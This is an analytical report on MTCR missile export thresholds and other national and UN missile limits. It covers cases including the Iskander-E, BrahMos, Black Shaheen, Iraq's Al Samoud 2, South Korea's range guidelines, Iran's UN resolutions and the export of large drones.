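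Solid-fuel missiles complicate the distinction between a smaller tank and a smaller fuel load. The manufacturer casts the propellant into the motor, and the buyer cannot add more in the field. If the manufacturer casts less propellant into a standard casing, the buyer would need a new motor to recover the range. It makes sense to treat this as a hardware limit, although an official could argue that "fully loaded" means as much propellant as the casing can hold.

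Some hardware limits are also easier to undo than others. A fuel-tank spacer that a mechanic can unbolt is little better than a software limit at preventing longer flights. The Annex doesn't specify how hard it must be for a buyer to restore a lost capability before that capability stops counting, so officials have to judge this themselves.

### Iskander-E

Russia reserves the Iskander-M for its own forces and sells the Iskander-E. CSIS reports that Armenia was the first buyer, in 2016, and that Algeria bought four regiments with 48 launchers in 2017. 38 North's *North Korea's Newest Ballistic Missile* (2019) states that Moscow can export the Iskander-E because its range and payload fall below the MTCR thresholds.

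If the catalogue figures describe the missile's real limits, it falls outside Category I. Adding 20 kg to the stated 480 kg payload would shorten the range by roughly 10 km, so the missile would carry 500 kg about 270 km. It would still come under Item 19, because by the simple formula it could reach 300 km with a payload only 40 to 50 kg lighter than stated. Russia, a member since 1995, should therefore review each sale under the rules for Category II.

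The published weights cast some doubt on the catalogue range. CSIS gives the Russian version a launch weight of 3,750 kg and a range of up to 500 km. Rosoboronexport gives the export missile a launch weight of 3,800 kg. If designers had cut the range from 500 to 280 km only by removing propellant, the export missile should be about 800 kg lighter than the Russian version, with a launch weight of a little under 3,000 kg. This estimate uses the simple formula with the notional missile's exhaust speed and losses.

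There are innocent explanations. The export missile could have a less energetic propellant, a heavier casing or ballast, or the catalogue could repeat the weight of the Russian version. But the limit could also be in the guidance software, and the public figures do not show which explanation is correct.

The missile's flight path adds to the uncertainty. According to 38 North, the Iskander flies on a flattened trajectory that stays below about 50 km, whereas the Annex bases range on the trajectory that carries the missile farthest. In the formula that ignores air, a 280 km arc with a 50 km peak corresponds to a launch angle of about 36 degrees. The same speed at 45 degrees would give 296 km, and a lower peak would imply an even greater maximum. These figures are only a rough guide, since the real missile manoeuvres in the air and gets some lift from it. Still, the 20 km margin below 300 km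 is small enough for the choice of trajectory to matter.

No independent flight data establishes the export version's range, so analysts have studied a similar missile. In a North Korean test, a missile that outwardly resembles the Iskander flew about 420 km. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used three computer programs to estimate that this missile could carry 500 kg about 450 km on the most efficient trajectory, a result it called comparable to the Iskander-M. The estimate supports the longer range of the Russian version, but it is weak evidence about the missiles in Armenia and Algeria, which may have different motors.

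Russia has continued to develop its own version. *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence said in August 2026 that Russian forces had begun using Iskanders with a longer range. The report concerns Russia's own forces, so it does not show that the export missile has hidden range either.

### BrahMos before and after India joined

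In 1998, India and Russia began developing the BrahMos from a Russian anti-ship missile, the Yakhont. The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* explains that they limited its range to 290 km because Russia belonged to the MTCR and India did not. India joined in June 2016. At a summit in Goa that October, the two countries agreed to extend the range to more than 600 km. The newspaper's sources said this would need only slight re-engineering.

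On 11 March 2017 India fired a BrahMos missile to 450 km. According to Livefist's *'True' BrahMos Unleashed Today, Next 900-km Weapon*, an Indian defence news report, engineers had taken less than a year to alter the software of the fire control system and the mission computer and make some parts of the propulsion system smaller. Sudhir Kumar Mishra, chief executive of BrahMos Aerospace, said the company would soon convert existing missiles as well.

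*India Boosts Range of BrahMos Cruise Missile* (Masterson, 2019) later reported a longer range of 500 km, which Mishra credited to India's membership. For a test in January 2024, India closed an area about 900 km long to aircraft. In *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With 'Enhanced Range' of 900 km*, Naval News took this as a strong sign that the missile could fly that far, but a safety zone is only indirect evidence because it can extend beyond the target.

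Indian commentators disagreed about what the 2017 test had shown. According to *Brahmos Displays Its 450-Km Reach* (2017), an article in the Indian magazine *Geopolitics*, India had downplayed the missile's true range for nearly two decades, which would mean the original BrahMos could fly farther than declared. But Mishra's account of smaller propulsion parts suggests at least some redesign.

The size of the increase from 290 to 450 km favours the magazine's view of that step. Under the Breguet equation, a cruise missile needs over 55 per cent more fuel to fly 55 per cent farther if its speed, engine efficiency, lift-to-drag ratio and weight without fuel stay the same. Shrinking a few components is unlikely to have made that much room. Some of the extra range probably came from fuel that the older missile already had room for, or from a more economical flight path that its software had not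 allowed.

The original missile also needed only 10 of the additional 160 km to reach 300 km. If software changes accounted for even a tenth of the improvement, the older hardware could already fly 300 km, and the Annex would have counted it as doing so. Years earlier, according to Arms Control Wonk, Colonel-General Anatoly Mazurkevich, who headed international cooperation at the Russian defence ministry, had told an Indian news agency that buyers could easily extend the missile's range. He gave this as a reason Moscow was "not keen" on selling it to other countries.

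The later versions look more like redesigned missiles. Naval News reported that older missiles could be upgraded, but that it was unclear whether they could reach the full 900 km. So the original BrahMos could probably fly further than its declared 290 km, but much of the growth towards 900 km probably came from new engineering. India and Russia have not published a breakdown that would confirm either judgment.

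Even if the BrahMos's range was under-declared, it was not necessarily a Category I missile. CSIS's *Extended Range BrahMos Cruise Missile Test Launched* gives the longer-range version a 300 kg warhead. If that version cannot carry 500 kg to 300 km, it belongs in Item 19, and Russia could have approved the longer range for India case by case before 2016. The strictest rule applies only to missiles that meet both thresholds, although Masterson writes that members could not supply India with technology for missiles that exceeded either one.

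India's entry into the regime probably changed the politics of the missile, though it did not formally change how Russia should treat it, since the Guidelines apply equally to sales to members and non-members. The United States had sanctioned a Russian space agency in 1992 for selling rocket engines to India, so Russia had good reason to avoid a similar dispute over a joint missile until the United States accepted India as a partner in the regime.

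### BrahMos exports since 2022

As a member, India now decides for itself whether to export the missile. The Philippines signed a contract worth about $375 million for three coastal batteries in January 2022 and had received all three by April 2025, according to Indian Defense News' *BrahMos Aerospace Secures Export Deals With Philippines, Vietnam And Indonesia* (2026). India's defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, said in May 2026 that Vietnam had also signed a contract, according to NDTV's *After Vietnam, Indonesia To Buy India's Brahmos* (2026).

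Indonesia followed with a memorandum of understanding on 7 July 2026. *After Philippines & Vietnam, BrahMos export queue swells* (Rana, 2026) put Indonesia's planned purchase of two batteries at around $200 million, with formal contracts still to come. Indian Defense News later quoted the company's chairman as saying that the company had finalised agreements with all three countries. He also described advanced talks with the Philippines on a second order that could include 60 missiles.

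Rana still gave the missile's range as 290 km in that July report on exports, nine years after India had fired one to 450 km. If India built the three buyers' missiles with the propulsion parts of its own longer-range missiles and limited their range only in software, they have the longer range under the Annex and belong at least in Item 19. If they have smaller tanks, 290 km may be accurate.

The danger also depends on the buyer's skills. India converted its missiles with the manufacturer's help, and a customer without that help might find the software hard to change. Under the Annex, officials disregard this difficulty when they determine a missile's range, but they can consider it when deciding whether to approve an Item 19 sale. As a further check, Russia retains a say in every BrahMos export.

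### Black Shaheen and the missing referee

The Black Shaheen dispute was among members of the regime, and the sellers, France and Britain, had helped to found it. The two countries had developed a stealthy air-launched cruise missile, called SCALP in France and Storm Shadow in Britain. In 1998 France announced the sale of a version, the Black Shaheen, to the United Arab Emirates. The United States objected that the missile fell into Category I.

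France and Britain responded that the missile complied because it flew less than 300 km at sea level, according to a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The United States calculated the range at altitude and got more than 400 km. Both figures could be right for the same missile with the same fuel, because flying low would only have to reduce its range by a little over a quarter to bring 400 km below 300 km.

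The manufacturer, MBDA, may also have reduced the export missile's fuel load, according to reports cited by Arms Control Wonk. But Arms Control Wonk notes that US Air Force intelligence still listed the missile's range as more than 250 miles, or about 400 km. That is roughly a fifth less than the range of the version in British and French service, which flies about 500 km.

For the hypothetical cruise missile with 300 kg of fuel, cutting the range by a fifth means removing about 22 per cent of the fuel. Cutting it from 500 to 300 km at the most efficient altitude would mean removing about 43 per cent. A reduction like the one reported could therefore be real and still leave the missile well over the threshold. The reduction would count under the current Annex only if MBDA had made the tank smaller.

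While the sale was still under negotiation, Douglas Barrie reported in *Flight International* that officials in member countries worried that the missile's modular construction might let a buyer exceed the limits. His sources said that if the missile fell into Category I, France would have to change the design or ask its partners for a one-off approval. But the Guidelines contain no such approval procedure, and France went ahead with the sale over the American objection.

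Members who disagree can talk to each other directly or raise the matter at the annual meeting, but neither step produces a ruling. The United States used the regime's meetings to change the rule for the future, and the 2002 definition of range removed the sea-level argument four years after France had announced the sale.

It did not stop the next sale. In October 2006, British officials told American officials that an arms package for Saudi Arabia would probably include Storm Shadow missiles similar to those in the Emirates. Arms Control Wonk inferred from trade reports, a photograph and an interview with a Saudi officer that the two countries had apparently reached an agreement by late 2009, though neither had confirmed it by 2011. The 2009 agreement drew little public protest.

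The new definition could not have prevented the sale by itself. It specified how Britain should calculate the missile's range, but a government may accept that a missile belongs in Category I and still approve the export as one of the "rare occasions" that the Guidelines permit. The sale to the Emirates had also set a precedent. Arms Control Wonk quotes a trade journalist who wrote that some people expected the Emirates' version to become an acceptable baseline for exports. The American firm Lockheed Martin, meanwhile, could not sell its comparable missile under Washington's reading of the rules.

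### Is designing to the threshold a way of gaming it?

Designing a missile to stay below a published limit is lawful, and it is how a limit influences designers who want to sell. Stopping at 290 km may seem to exploit the rule, since the last 10 km make hardly any military difference, but the missile should be compared with the one the buyer would otherwise have received. If a maker has a 500 km missile and builds a 290 km version with smaller tanks, the buyer gets 210 km less range, which is what the control is for.

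The British company GEC-Marconi, for example, offered the Emirates a rival to the Black Shaheen called the Centaur. Barrie reported that the Ministry of Defence rejected the first design because it believed a buyer could increase the range too easily, then approved a revised one. The company could still offer a missile, but one whose range the government considered harder to extend.

The ministry had asked for more than the Annex strictly requires, because "capable of" does not cover what a missile could do after being rebuilt. But if a government ignored easy modifications, makers would have an incentive to build in limits that a customer could quickly remove. The British approach removes that incentive, but it gives officials more discretion and leaves makers less certain about what they may sell.

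Even a genuine range reduction is only a partial safeguard. A buyer can learn from the shorter-range missile, ask the maker for an upgrade later, or fit a lighter warhead to gain range and accept less damage at the target. A maker that also produces a longer-range version has the parts and knowledge to convert the export model, as BrahMos Aerospace converted India's own missiles. These are reasons to examine the sale under the case-by-case rules, but they don't mean the reduction is fake.

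The charge of gaming is justified when the hardware can exceed the declared figure and the lower figure rests only on a label, a part-filled tank or a line of software. An official who has the tank volumes, motor data and flight software can usually tell whether this is the case. Other governments often have only the brochure and whatever their intelligence services can learn. They cannot make the seller's government share the data when it also wants the sale, as France did with the Black Shaheen.

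## How have other missile limits dealt with the trade-off?

The trade-off between range and payload also affected limits on missiles in Iraq, South Korea and Iran. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraqi ballistic missiles that could fly more than 150 km, whatever they carried. The United States let South Korea build missiles with heavier warheads if their range was shorter. The Security Council's resolutions on Iran set no payload or range limit and referred to nuclear weapons instead. Unlike the MTCR, which covers only exports, these limits applied to what a country built or tested for itself.

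### Iraq: 150 km with any payload

Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up "all ballistic missiles with a range greater than 150 kilometres", along with their major parts and the factories that made or repaired them. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect Iraq's weapons, and UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) repeats the resolution's wording, which specifies no payload. Iraq had recently turned the Scud-B into the longer-range al-Hussein, partly by using a lighter warhead, so it could have exploited a limit that specified no payload.

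The monitoring plan that the Council approved later that year dealt with this by banning any unmanned delivery system that could fly more than 150 km "regardless of payload", according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). UNMOVIC was the inspection commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

Under that wording, Iraq could not bring a missile below the limit by specifying a heavier warhead. Read literally, the rule is very strict, because a missile flies farthest with no payload. By the simple formula, the notional missile flies 273 km with 1,000 kg but 693 km with no payload. A missile with the same empty mass and just enough propellant to fly 150 km without a payload would carry 500 kg only about 65 km.

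The inspectors do not seem to have applied the literal reading consistently. UNMOVIC wrote that they could assess the range of a fully developed missile from technical documents and flight tests "with a known standard payload". Iraq's solid-fuel Al Fatah was meant to fly 145 km with a warhead of about 300 kg. A slightly lighter warhead would almost certainly have taken it past 150 km, yet UNMOVIC had still not decided whether to ban it when the inspectors left in March 2003. This suggests they were judging the missile with its intended warhead, although doubts about Iraq's data could also explain the delay.

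### Why the inspectors limited diameter and engines

A missile still under development was harder to judge, because its range in a test depended on its fuel load, its payload and when its engine shut off, and Iraq could change all of these later.

Between 1991 and 1993, Iraq secretly worked on the G-1, a ground-to-ground missile that used major parts of the SA-2, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. It admitted this only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industry, defected in 1995. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Iraq said the G-1 stayed within the limit with a 450 kg warhead and a reduced fuel load, but UNSCOM assessed that it was inherently capable of flying farther.

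Iraq had planned to limit the range with smaller fuel tanks but admitted that it never installed them. UNMOVIC concluded that even with those tanks, the missile would have flown past 150 km with a lighter warhead. Smaller tanks are a hardware limit, but they help only if they are small enough to keep the range down with a light payload too.

UNSCOM therefore added limits on features that inspectors could check more easily than range. In 1994 it limited the body diameter of Iraq's liquid-fuel missile to 600 mm and banned Iraq from converting SA-2s into ground-to-ground missiles. In 1997, after evaluating the first prototype of the Al Samoud missile, it banned SA-2 components from all ground-to-ground missiles.

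An inspector can measure a missile's diameter with a tape, and the diameter limits how much fuel will fit. For tanks of the same length, volume grows with the square of the diameter, so a 760 mm body holds about 1.6 times as much as a 600 mm body and 2.3 times as much as a 500 mm one. Under the engine rule, inspectors could likewise identify an SA-2 engine by looking at it, without knowing how long Iraq meant to run it.

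These substitutes for range could also rule out a harmless design. An Iraqi engineer told the inspectors that a 760 mm body made the missile more stable because it improved the ratio of length to diameter. NTI also gives flight stability as the reason Iraq wanted a wider missile. That explanation is plausible, and a wide missile with short tanks could still have had a short range. Breaking the 600 mm rule was therefore a warning sign but not proof that a missile could fly more than 150 km.

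Iraq never formally accepted the extra limits, but according to UNMOVIC, it produced no missiles that broke them until the inspectors withdrew in December 1998.

### The judgment on the Al Samoud 2

Iraq began developing the Al Samoud 2 in 2001, while no inspectors were in the country. The missile had a 760 mm body and a modified SA-2 engine, so it broke both of UNSCOM's extra limits. Inspections resumed in November 2002, and on 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration that included the missile's test results. Of 23 test flights, 13 went farther than 150 km and the longest reached 183 km, according to UNMOVIC.

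Iraq still maintained that the missile was legal. Dawn's *Iraq may lose Al Samoud II* (2003) reported that Iraq said the missiles in the long flights had no warheads or guidance systems and so were lighter than the finished weapon. This explanation was physically plausible, but it was no defence if the limit applied regardless of payload.

As well as relying on that wording, UNMOVIC brought together missile experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States in New York on 10 and 11 February 2003. The *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) states that, after these assessments, UNMOVIC concluded that all variants of the missile were "inherently capable" of flying more than 150 km. China and the United States had used the same phrase in their 1994 statement on missile exports.

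UNMOVIC's March working document described the experts' finding as applying to the missile "as deployed". That answers Iraq's defence more directly, because the finding no longer depended on test missiles carrying less than their normal load. But the quarterly report leaves out the range the experts calculated, so readers cannot tell how far over the limit they thought the missile could go.

The Al Fatah had flown up to 161 km in tests, but the experts reached no verdict on it because they wanted Iraq to clarify its data first. UNMOVIC later explained that flight results depend on the weather and the test settings, so experts have to judge whether a missile close to the limit is allowed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the Al Fatah was also prohibited.

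A long test flight is still stronger evidence than a short one. A flight of 183 km shows that a missile can go that far with the same load and in the same conditions, but a flight of 140 km doesn't rule out a longer range, since the missile's makers may have left fuel out or shut the engine off early.

UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the Al Samoud 2 on 21 February. Hans Blix, who led the commission, told the Security Council in March that Iraqi officials had tried to persuade him the missiles were within the limit but had since accepted their destruction. The speech is on Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world.

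The inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 missiles between 1 March and their withdrawal shortly before the invasion. UNMOVIC's 2006 summary lists 97 missiles as declared, of which 25 remained, along with 326 engines. Its working document of March 2003 had given a total of 76 missiles.

The sources also differ on how many warheads were destroyed. A joint press statement issued by the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear inspection agency, gives 47 by 17 March. UNMOVIC's 2006 summary gives 74, which is consistent with its own figures of 112 declared and 38 remaining.

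The 150 km limit also applied to drones. Iraq said the L-29, a training jet it had converted into a drone, could fly about 80 km, but this was the distance at which the ground station could still control it. Under the MTCR's definition of range, which members agreed in 2002, such a limit does not count. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq's drones "had achieved prohibited ranges". That wording leaves open whether any of them could have done so with a different control system.

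### South Korea: a limit written as a curve

South Korea accepted its first missile limit in 1979, the year after the missile test that worried Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes the agreement as a classified understanding between the two governments. South Korea could build ballistic missiles with a range of up to 180 km, and the United States would help with the technology. CSIS's *South Korea Looking at Heavier Missile Payloads* (2017) adds that the range limit applied with a payload of 500 kg.

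In 2001 the two governments raised the range limit to 300 km and kept the payload limit the same (Davenport, 2012, *South Korea Extends Missile Range*). These are the MTCR's thresholds, but here they capped what South Korea could develop for its own forces.

NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* says that during the negotiations Washington demanded the right to inspect missile factories and to receive information before each stage of research, development, production and deployment. It also wanted a ban on research into missiles with a range of more than 300 km and disclosure of civilian rocket research. With that access, American officials could have checked a missile's design without waiting for a flight test, and seen whether a civilian rocket programme was producing technology for a longer-range missile.

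In October 2012 South Korea and the United States agreed on a range of 800 km with a 500 kg payload, enough to reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. NTI reports that a "trade-off" article let the payload rise "in inverse proportion to range", so a missile could carry a heavier warhead only if its range was reduced. Missiles fired from central South Korea, where most of the bases were, needed less range to cover the North and could carry more than a tonne.

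Strict inverse proportion would mean that payload multiplied by range could not exceed 400,000 kg-km, the product of 500 kg and 800 km. A missile's range falls more slowly than that as its payload rises. The last column below applies the simple formula to a missile that just reaches 800 km with 500 kg. This missile has the same empty mass, exhaust speed and losses as the notional missile, but carries about 6,330 kg of propellant.

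| Payload (kg) | Range allowed by strict inverse proportion (km) | Estimated range of the missile (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 800 | 800 |
| 750 | 533 | 669 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 566 |
| 1,333 | 300 | 460 |

A missile built to the 800 km limit would break the strict rule with every heavier payload. If the rule covered everything the hardware could do, South Korea would have to build a weaker missile or make the 800 km missile unable to carry a heavy warhead. If it covered only the missile as South Korea configured it, South Korea could make the same design comply by loading less fuel or cutting off the engine earlier.

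The press accounts describe the trade-off in words, so the negotiators may have used a gentler curve that was closer to a real missile's performance. In that case, South Korea could have fitted a heavier warhead to an 800 km missile without shrinking the missile.

Payloads below 500 kg raise a different problem. The missile in the table would fly about 970 km with 250 kg aboard. A range limit in strict inverse proportion to payload would allow 1,600 km, but nothing in the accounts suggests that Washington had agreed to anything beyond 800 km. The curve therefore seems to have applied only to heavier payloads, and a verifier would still have needed to know whether the 800 km limit covered flights with lighter ones.

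A limit written as a curve still has an advantage over a single pair of numbers. The missile must stay below the curve at every payload, so its maker gains nothing by quoting its range at a convenient payload. But the verifier then has to establish the missile's performance at every payload.

For cruise missiles and drones, the 2012 terms were closer to the MTCR's rule that a system counts only if it meets both thresholds. South Korea could build cruise missiles of any range if they carried less than 500 kg, and drones with any payload if they flew no more than 300 km, according to Army Technology's *US approves range extension of South Korea's ballistic missiles*. China-US Focus instead gives a maximum drone payload of 2,500 kg at a range of 300 km, with no payload limit at shorter ranges.

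Arms Control Wonk's *RoK Missile Rationale Roulette* (2012) argued that the new terms pleased South Korea's ruling party in an election year and hardly anyone else. Pressure for heavier warheads continued in South Korea, and CSIS reported in July 2017 that Seoul was seeking them.

In November 2017 the two governments removed the payload limit for ballistic missiles but kept the 800 km range limit. That brought back the original problem, because South Korea could now build a missile to carry a very heavy warhead 800 km and later fit a lighter one to reach farther. For example, a missile with an empty mass of 2,400 kg and the notional missile's engine performance would need about 16,400 kg of propellant to carry 2,000 kg that far. The same missile carrying 500 kg would have a range of about 1,300 km by the simple formula.

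The two governments revised the guidelines again in July 2020, this time to let South Korea use solid fuel in space launchers. The Carnegie Endowment warned that weapons South Korea was already developing under an earlier revision might increase the risk of misperception in the region. In May 2021, Presidents Moon Jae-in and Joe Biden ended the guidelines. South Korea still belongs to the MTCR, but membership limits only its exports.

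### Iran: "capable" and "designed to be capable"

In Resolution 1929 of June 2010, the Security Council decided that Iran must not undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches. In Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed the nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers, the Council instead "called upon" Iran not to undertake activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering such weapons.

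The first change weakened the obligation, because the Council normally uses "decides" to bind a state and "calls upon" to make an appeal. The second change raised the question of whether a missile's performance was still enough to bring it under the resolution, or whether its designers had to have intended it to carry nuclear weapons.

In letters to the UN after Iranian missile tests, France, Germany, Britain and the United States used the MTCR's Category I threshold to argue that a missile able to carry 500 kg to 300 km was inherently capable of delivering a nuclear weapon. By their argument, engineers who design a missile to have that performance have designed it to be capable of nuclear delivery, even if they expect it to carry conventional explosives.

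Figures from Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project, show which missiles this would cover. The Shahab-1, a version of the Scud-B, carries at least 770 kg up to 300 km and is clearly in Category I. The Fateh-110 carries about 450 kg to 300 km, so with 500 kg it would fall slightly short of that range. Iran Watch lists another solid-fuel missile with a range of 500 km and a payload of 350 kg. If it weighs about 3,500 kg at launch and has the same exhaust speed and losses as the notional missile, it could carry 500 kg about 400 km. That would put it in Category I, although its stated payload is below the 500 kg threshold.

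Iran replied that it had no nuclear weapons programme and had designed its missiles only for conventional warheads. It also argued that the negotiators had deliberately added "designed to be" to exclude such missiles. Russia supported this reading. It objected that the MTCR was an informal export arrangement that governments had never intended to define Iran's obligations, and that nobody had shown that Iran's missiles had design features specific to nuclear warheads.

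The wording favours Iran and Russia on this point. If "designed to be capable" meant the same as "capable", the extra words would be redundant. The MTCR Annex also distinguishes items "capable of" a use from items "designed or modified" for it. The next paragraph of Resolution 2231's missile provisions used the MTCR's list to control sales of missile technology to Iran, so the drafters knew the MTCR's rules. They could have included its range and payload thresholds in the paragraph on missile activity, but did not.

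The Western governments had a better case on practical risk. A missile designed for a one-tonne conventional warhead can probably carry a nuclear one of similar mass and size. Iran would still need to fit the warhead and make it survive re-entry, but it might not need a new missile. If the restriction covered only missiles built expressly for nuclear weapons, Iran could perfect most of the delivery system before the restriction applied.

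There was evidence about design for one missile, the Shahab-3. In November 2011 the IAEA reported on documents describing studies from 2002 and 2003 of how to fit a new spherical payload into the missile's re-entry vehicle. The agency considered the payload consistent with a nuclear device, but Iran called the documents forgeries. If the documents are genuine, they show that some Iranian engineers had studied a nuclear use for the missile, but not that its original designers had built it for that use or that later missiles had the same purpose.

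The paragraph on missile activity expired on 18 October 2023. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain told the Security Council that Iran was in significant breach of the nuclear agreement. This started a 30-day procedure that would bring back the earlier resolutions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The Council did not vote to do so, and the three governments and the United States hold that Resolution 1929 has applied again since 28 September 2025. In their view, Iran must therefore stop all activity on missiles "capable of" delivering nuclear weapons, whatever their designers intended.

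Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the three governments had no right to use the procedure and that Resolution 2231 and its remaining restrictions ended on 18 October 2025. In their view, the UN no longer limits Iran's missiles.

Even if the Western governments are right, the restored resolution does not state how heavy a nuclear warhead is or how far a missile must carry it. If Iran could build a warhead lighter than 500 kg, the resolution would also cover some missiles outside Category I.

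### What a verifier had to establish

The wording of each limit determined which facts a verifier needed:

| Limit | What the verifier had to establish | Most useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, over 150 km regardless of payload | The longest range the missile could reach | Design data, checked against flight tests | How light a payload to assume |
| South Korea from 2012, heavier payload at shorter range | Range at every permitted payload | Masses, engine data and structural limits | Whether the rule covered the hardware or only the missile as fitted out |
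| Iran, "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | Whether the missile could carry a nuclear warhead | Design data and an estimate of the warhead's mass and size | No agreed warhead or minimum range |
| Iran, "designed to be capable" | On the Iranian and Russian reading, what the designers intended | Design documents, interviews and warhead fittings | Iran held most of the evidence |

Outsiders could answer these questions much better when they had access. In Iraq, the UN could inspect factories, watch engine tests, install cameras, tag equipment, search computers and compare Iraq's records with those of foreign suppliers. UNMOVIC claimed that its resulting missile assessments were more accurate than other estimates. It was judging its own work, but the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed one important result, that all but two of Iraq's 819 imported Scuds were accounted for.

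Outside analysts usually work from photographs, tracking data and sometimes wreckage. They can often show that a missile is far above a threshold, but not always which side of it a borderline missile falls on. It is much harder for them to determine a missile's purpose. Two warheads with the same mass, balance and outer shape fly the same path, even if one is nuclear and the other conventional. A verifier can learn a good deal from a flight test about what a missile can do, but needs the designers' documents, their testimony or the warhead itself for evidence of what they intended.

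## How did the capability test come to restrict large drones and missile interceptors?

Category I covers any unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg to 300 km, whatever its purpose, and some surveillance drones are now large enough to do that. A government that wants to export one faces the same strong presumption of denial as it would for a cruise missile built to carry a nuclear warhead. The presumption also applies to some missile interceptors, because their rocket motors could carry a heavier payload to a target on the ground.

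The United States tried to amend the rule for slower drones but could not get the other members to agree. In July 2020 it adopted its own speed threshold, and since September 2025 it has reviewed drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters. None of these steps changed the MTCR's text.

### The cost of ignoring purpose

The American drones in this position include General Atomics' Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk, Kimball reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. He adds that Washington had refused requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for drones able to carry large payloads. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists four buyers of American Category I drones, all members of the regime: France, Italy, Germany and Britain.

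In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, argued that many unmanned aerial systems (UAS) meet the definition only technically and pose nothing like the nuclear threat the founders had in mind. The founders' reasoning partly supports him. When they left manned aircraft out of the regime, an American official explained that missiles offered far greater speed and surprise. A drone cruising at 360 km/h takes 50 minutes to cover 300 km, while a ballistic missile takes about five minutes.

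A slow drone can still be dangerous. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts have warned for at least 25 years that a buyer could convert some drones into cruise missiles, though RAND, an American research institute, played down this risk in 2014 and 2018. Other observers worry about drones spraying chemical and biological agents, which doesn't require a fast aircraft. The MTCR's intended-use test would apply to such a sale only if the exporting government found out what the buyer was planning.

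The test covers many aircraft that nobody will ever use to deliver weapons of mass destruction. That is a drawback, but a narrower rule would be better only if officials had another way to identify the dangerous sales. Judging a drone by its intended use means trusting the buyer not to change that use later.

### Fuel, payload and the flight home

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in one short push and cannot come back, but a drone's range depends on how much fuel its operator loads, how high and fast it flies, and whether it has to return. The Annex fixes some of these variables by defining range as the longest one-way flight at the most efficient speed and altitude. An official still has to work out how much the drone can lift and how much fuel it can carry with that load.

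Published figures allow a rough example. At 360 km/h, a high-altitude drone with the 24-hour endurance given in the MTCR's handbook has a range of 8,640 km. Suppose that such a drone takes off at 5,000 kg, made up of 3,000 kg of empty aircraft, 1,800 kg of fuel and 200 kg of sensors. These masses are assumptions, not the data of a real aircraft. The Breguet equation, fitted to the range of 8,640 km, gives these results if every extra kilogram of payload replaces a kilogram of fuel:

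| Payload (kg) | Fuel (kg) | One-way range (km) | Farthest point if the drone returns (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 8,640 | 4,320 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 6,910 | 3,450 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 2,040 | 1,020 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 390 | 195 |

With 500 kg aboard, the drone can fly more than 20 times the 300 km threshold. If a low, fast flight cut that range to a third, it would still be about 2,300 km, so the sea-level argument that France and Britain made for the Black Shaheen would not put this drone below the threshold. Counting the return flight changes the result only at the bottom of the table, where the drone can fly more than 300 km one way but cannot fly that far out and back.

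The drone's category therefore depends on whether its structure can bear 500 kg, and even a certified weight limit may not settle that. Such a limit normally leaves a margin for gusts, hard landings and years of use, but a buyer who expects to lose the aircraft on its first attack could use that margin to carry more weight. The Annex does not specify which limit an official should apply.

### The attempt to add a speed threshold

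The United States presented a white paper on drone exports to the other members in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed an amendment under which governments would treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, although these drones would formally stay in Category I. The change would not apply to cruise missiles, whatever their speed. The proposal also included a definition of "cruise missile" and a method for determining a drone's speed, which the Annex lacked.

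This would have refined the capability test, since maximum speed, like range, is a property of the aircraft and does not depend on the buyer's plans. Speed is also harder to trade against payload. A lighter load can add thousands of kilometres to a drone's range but has much less effect on its top speed, which depends mostly on engine power, drag and the strength of the airframe. A single figure would therefore be enough to describe top speed, whereas describing the trade-off between range and payload requires a curve.

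Speed still needs a definition. According to Ford, the American method assumed no wind and a standard atmosphere, as the Annex does for range. It took the aircraft's "never-exceed speed" or maximum operating speed from existing airworthiness standards, which would have given officials a figure that engineers already use. But a manufacturer might certify a drone for 790 km/h when the hardware could withstand higher speeds. The rule would then depend on declared performance again, unless officials checked the engineering behind the certificate.

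Ford justified 800 km/h by saying it covered a wide range of surveillance drones but was below the speeds of known cruise missiles. During the talks the United States lowered its proposal to 700 km/h to widen that gap, and it excluded drones specially designed for stealth. Members discussed the idea at five technical meetings, two annual plenaries and many bilateral talks, but they still had no consensus by July 2020. Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" without naming anyone, and under the MTCR's rules a single government could have been enough to block the change.

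### The 2020 decision

On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would unilaterally apply the original speed threshold of 800 km/h. The State Department's fact sheet, reprinted as Airscope's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, described this as "invoking its national discretion". The policy did not apply to cruise missiles, so Ford saw no need for the wider gap offered in the negotiations.

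The United States would now treat some slower Category I drones as Category II. Advanced combat drones, cruise missiles and hypersonic vehicles still faced a presumption of denial. Buyers still needed American permission to arm an unarmed drone, and the government still did not allow exports of the technology for making complete Category I drones. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it.

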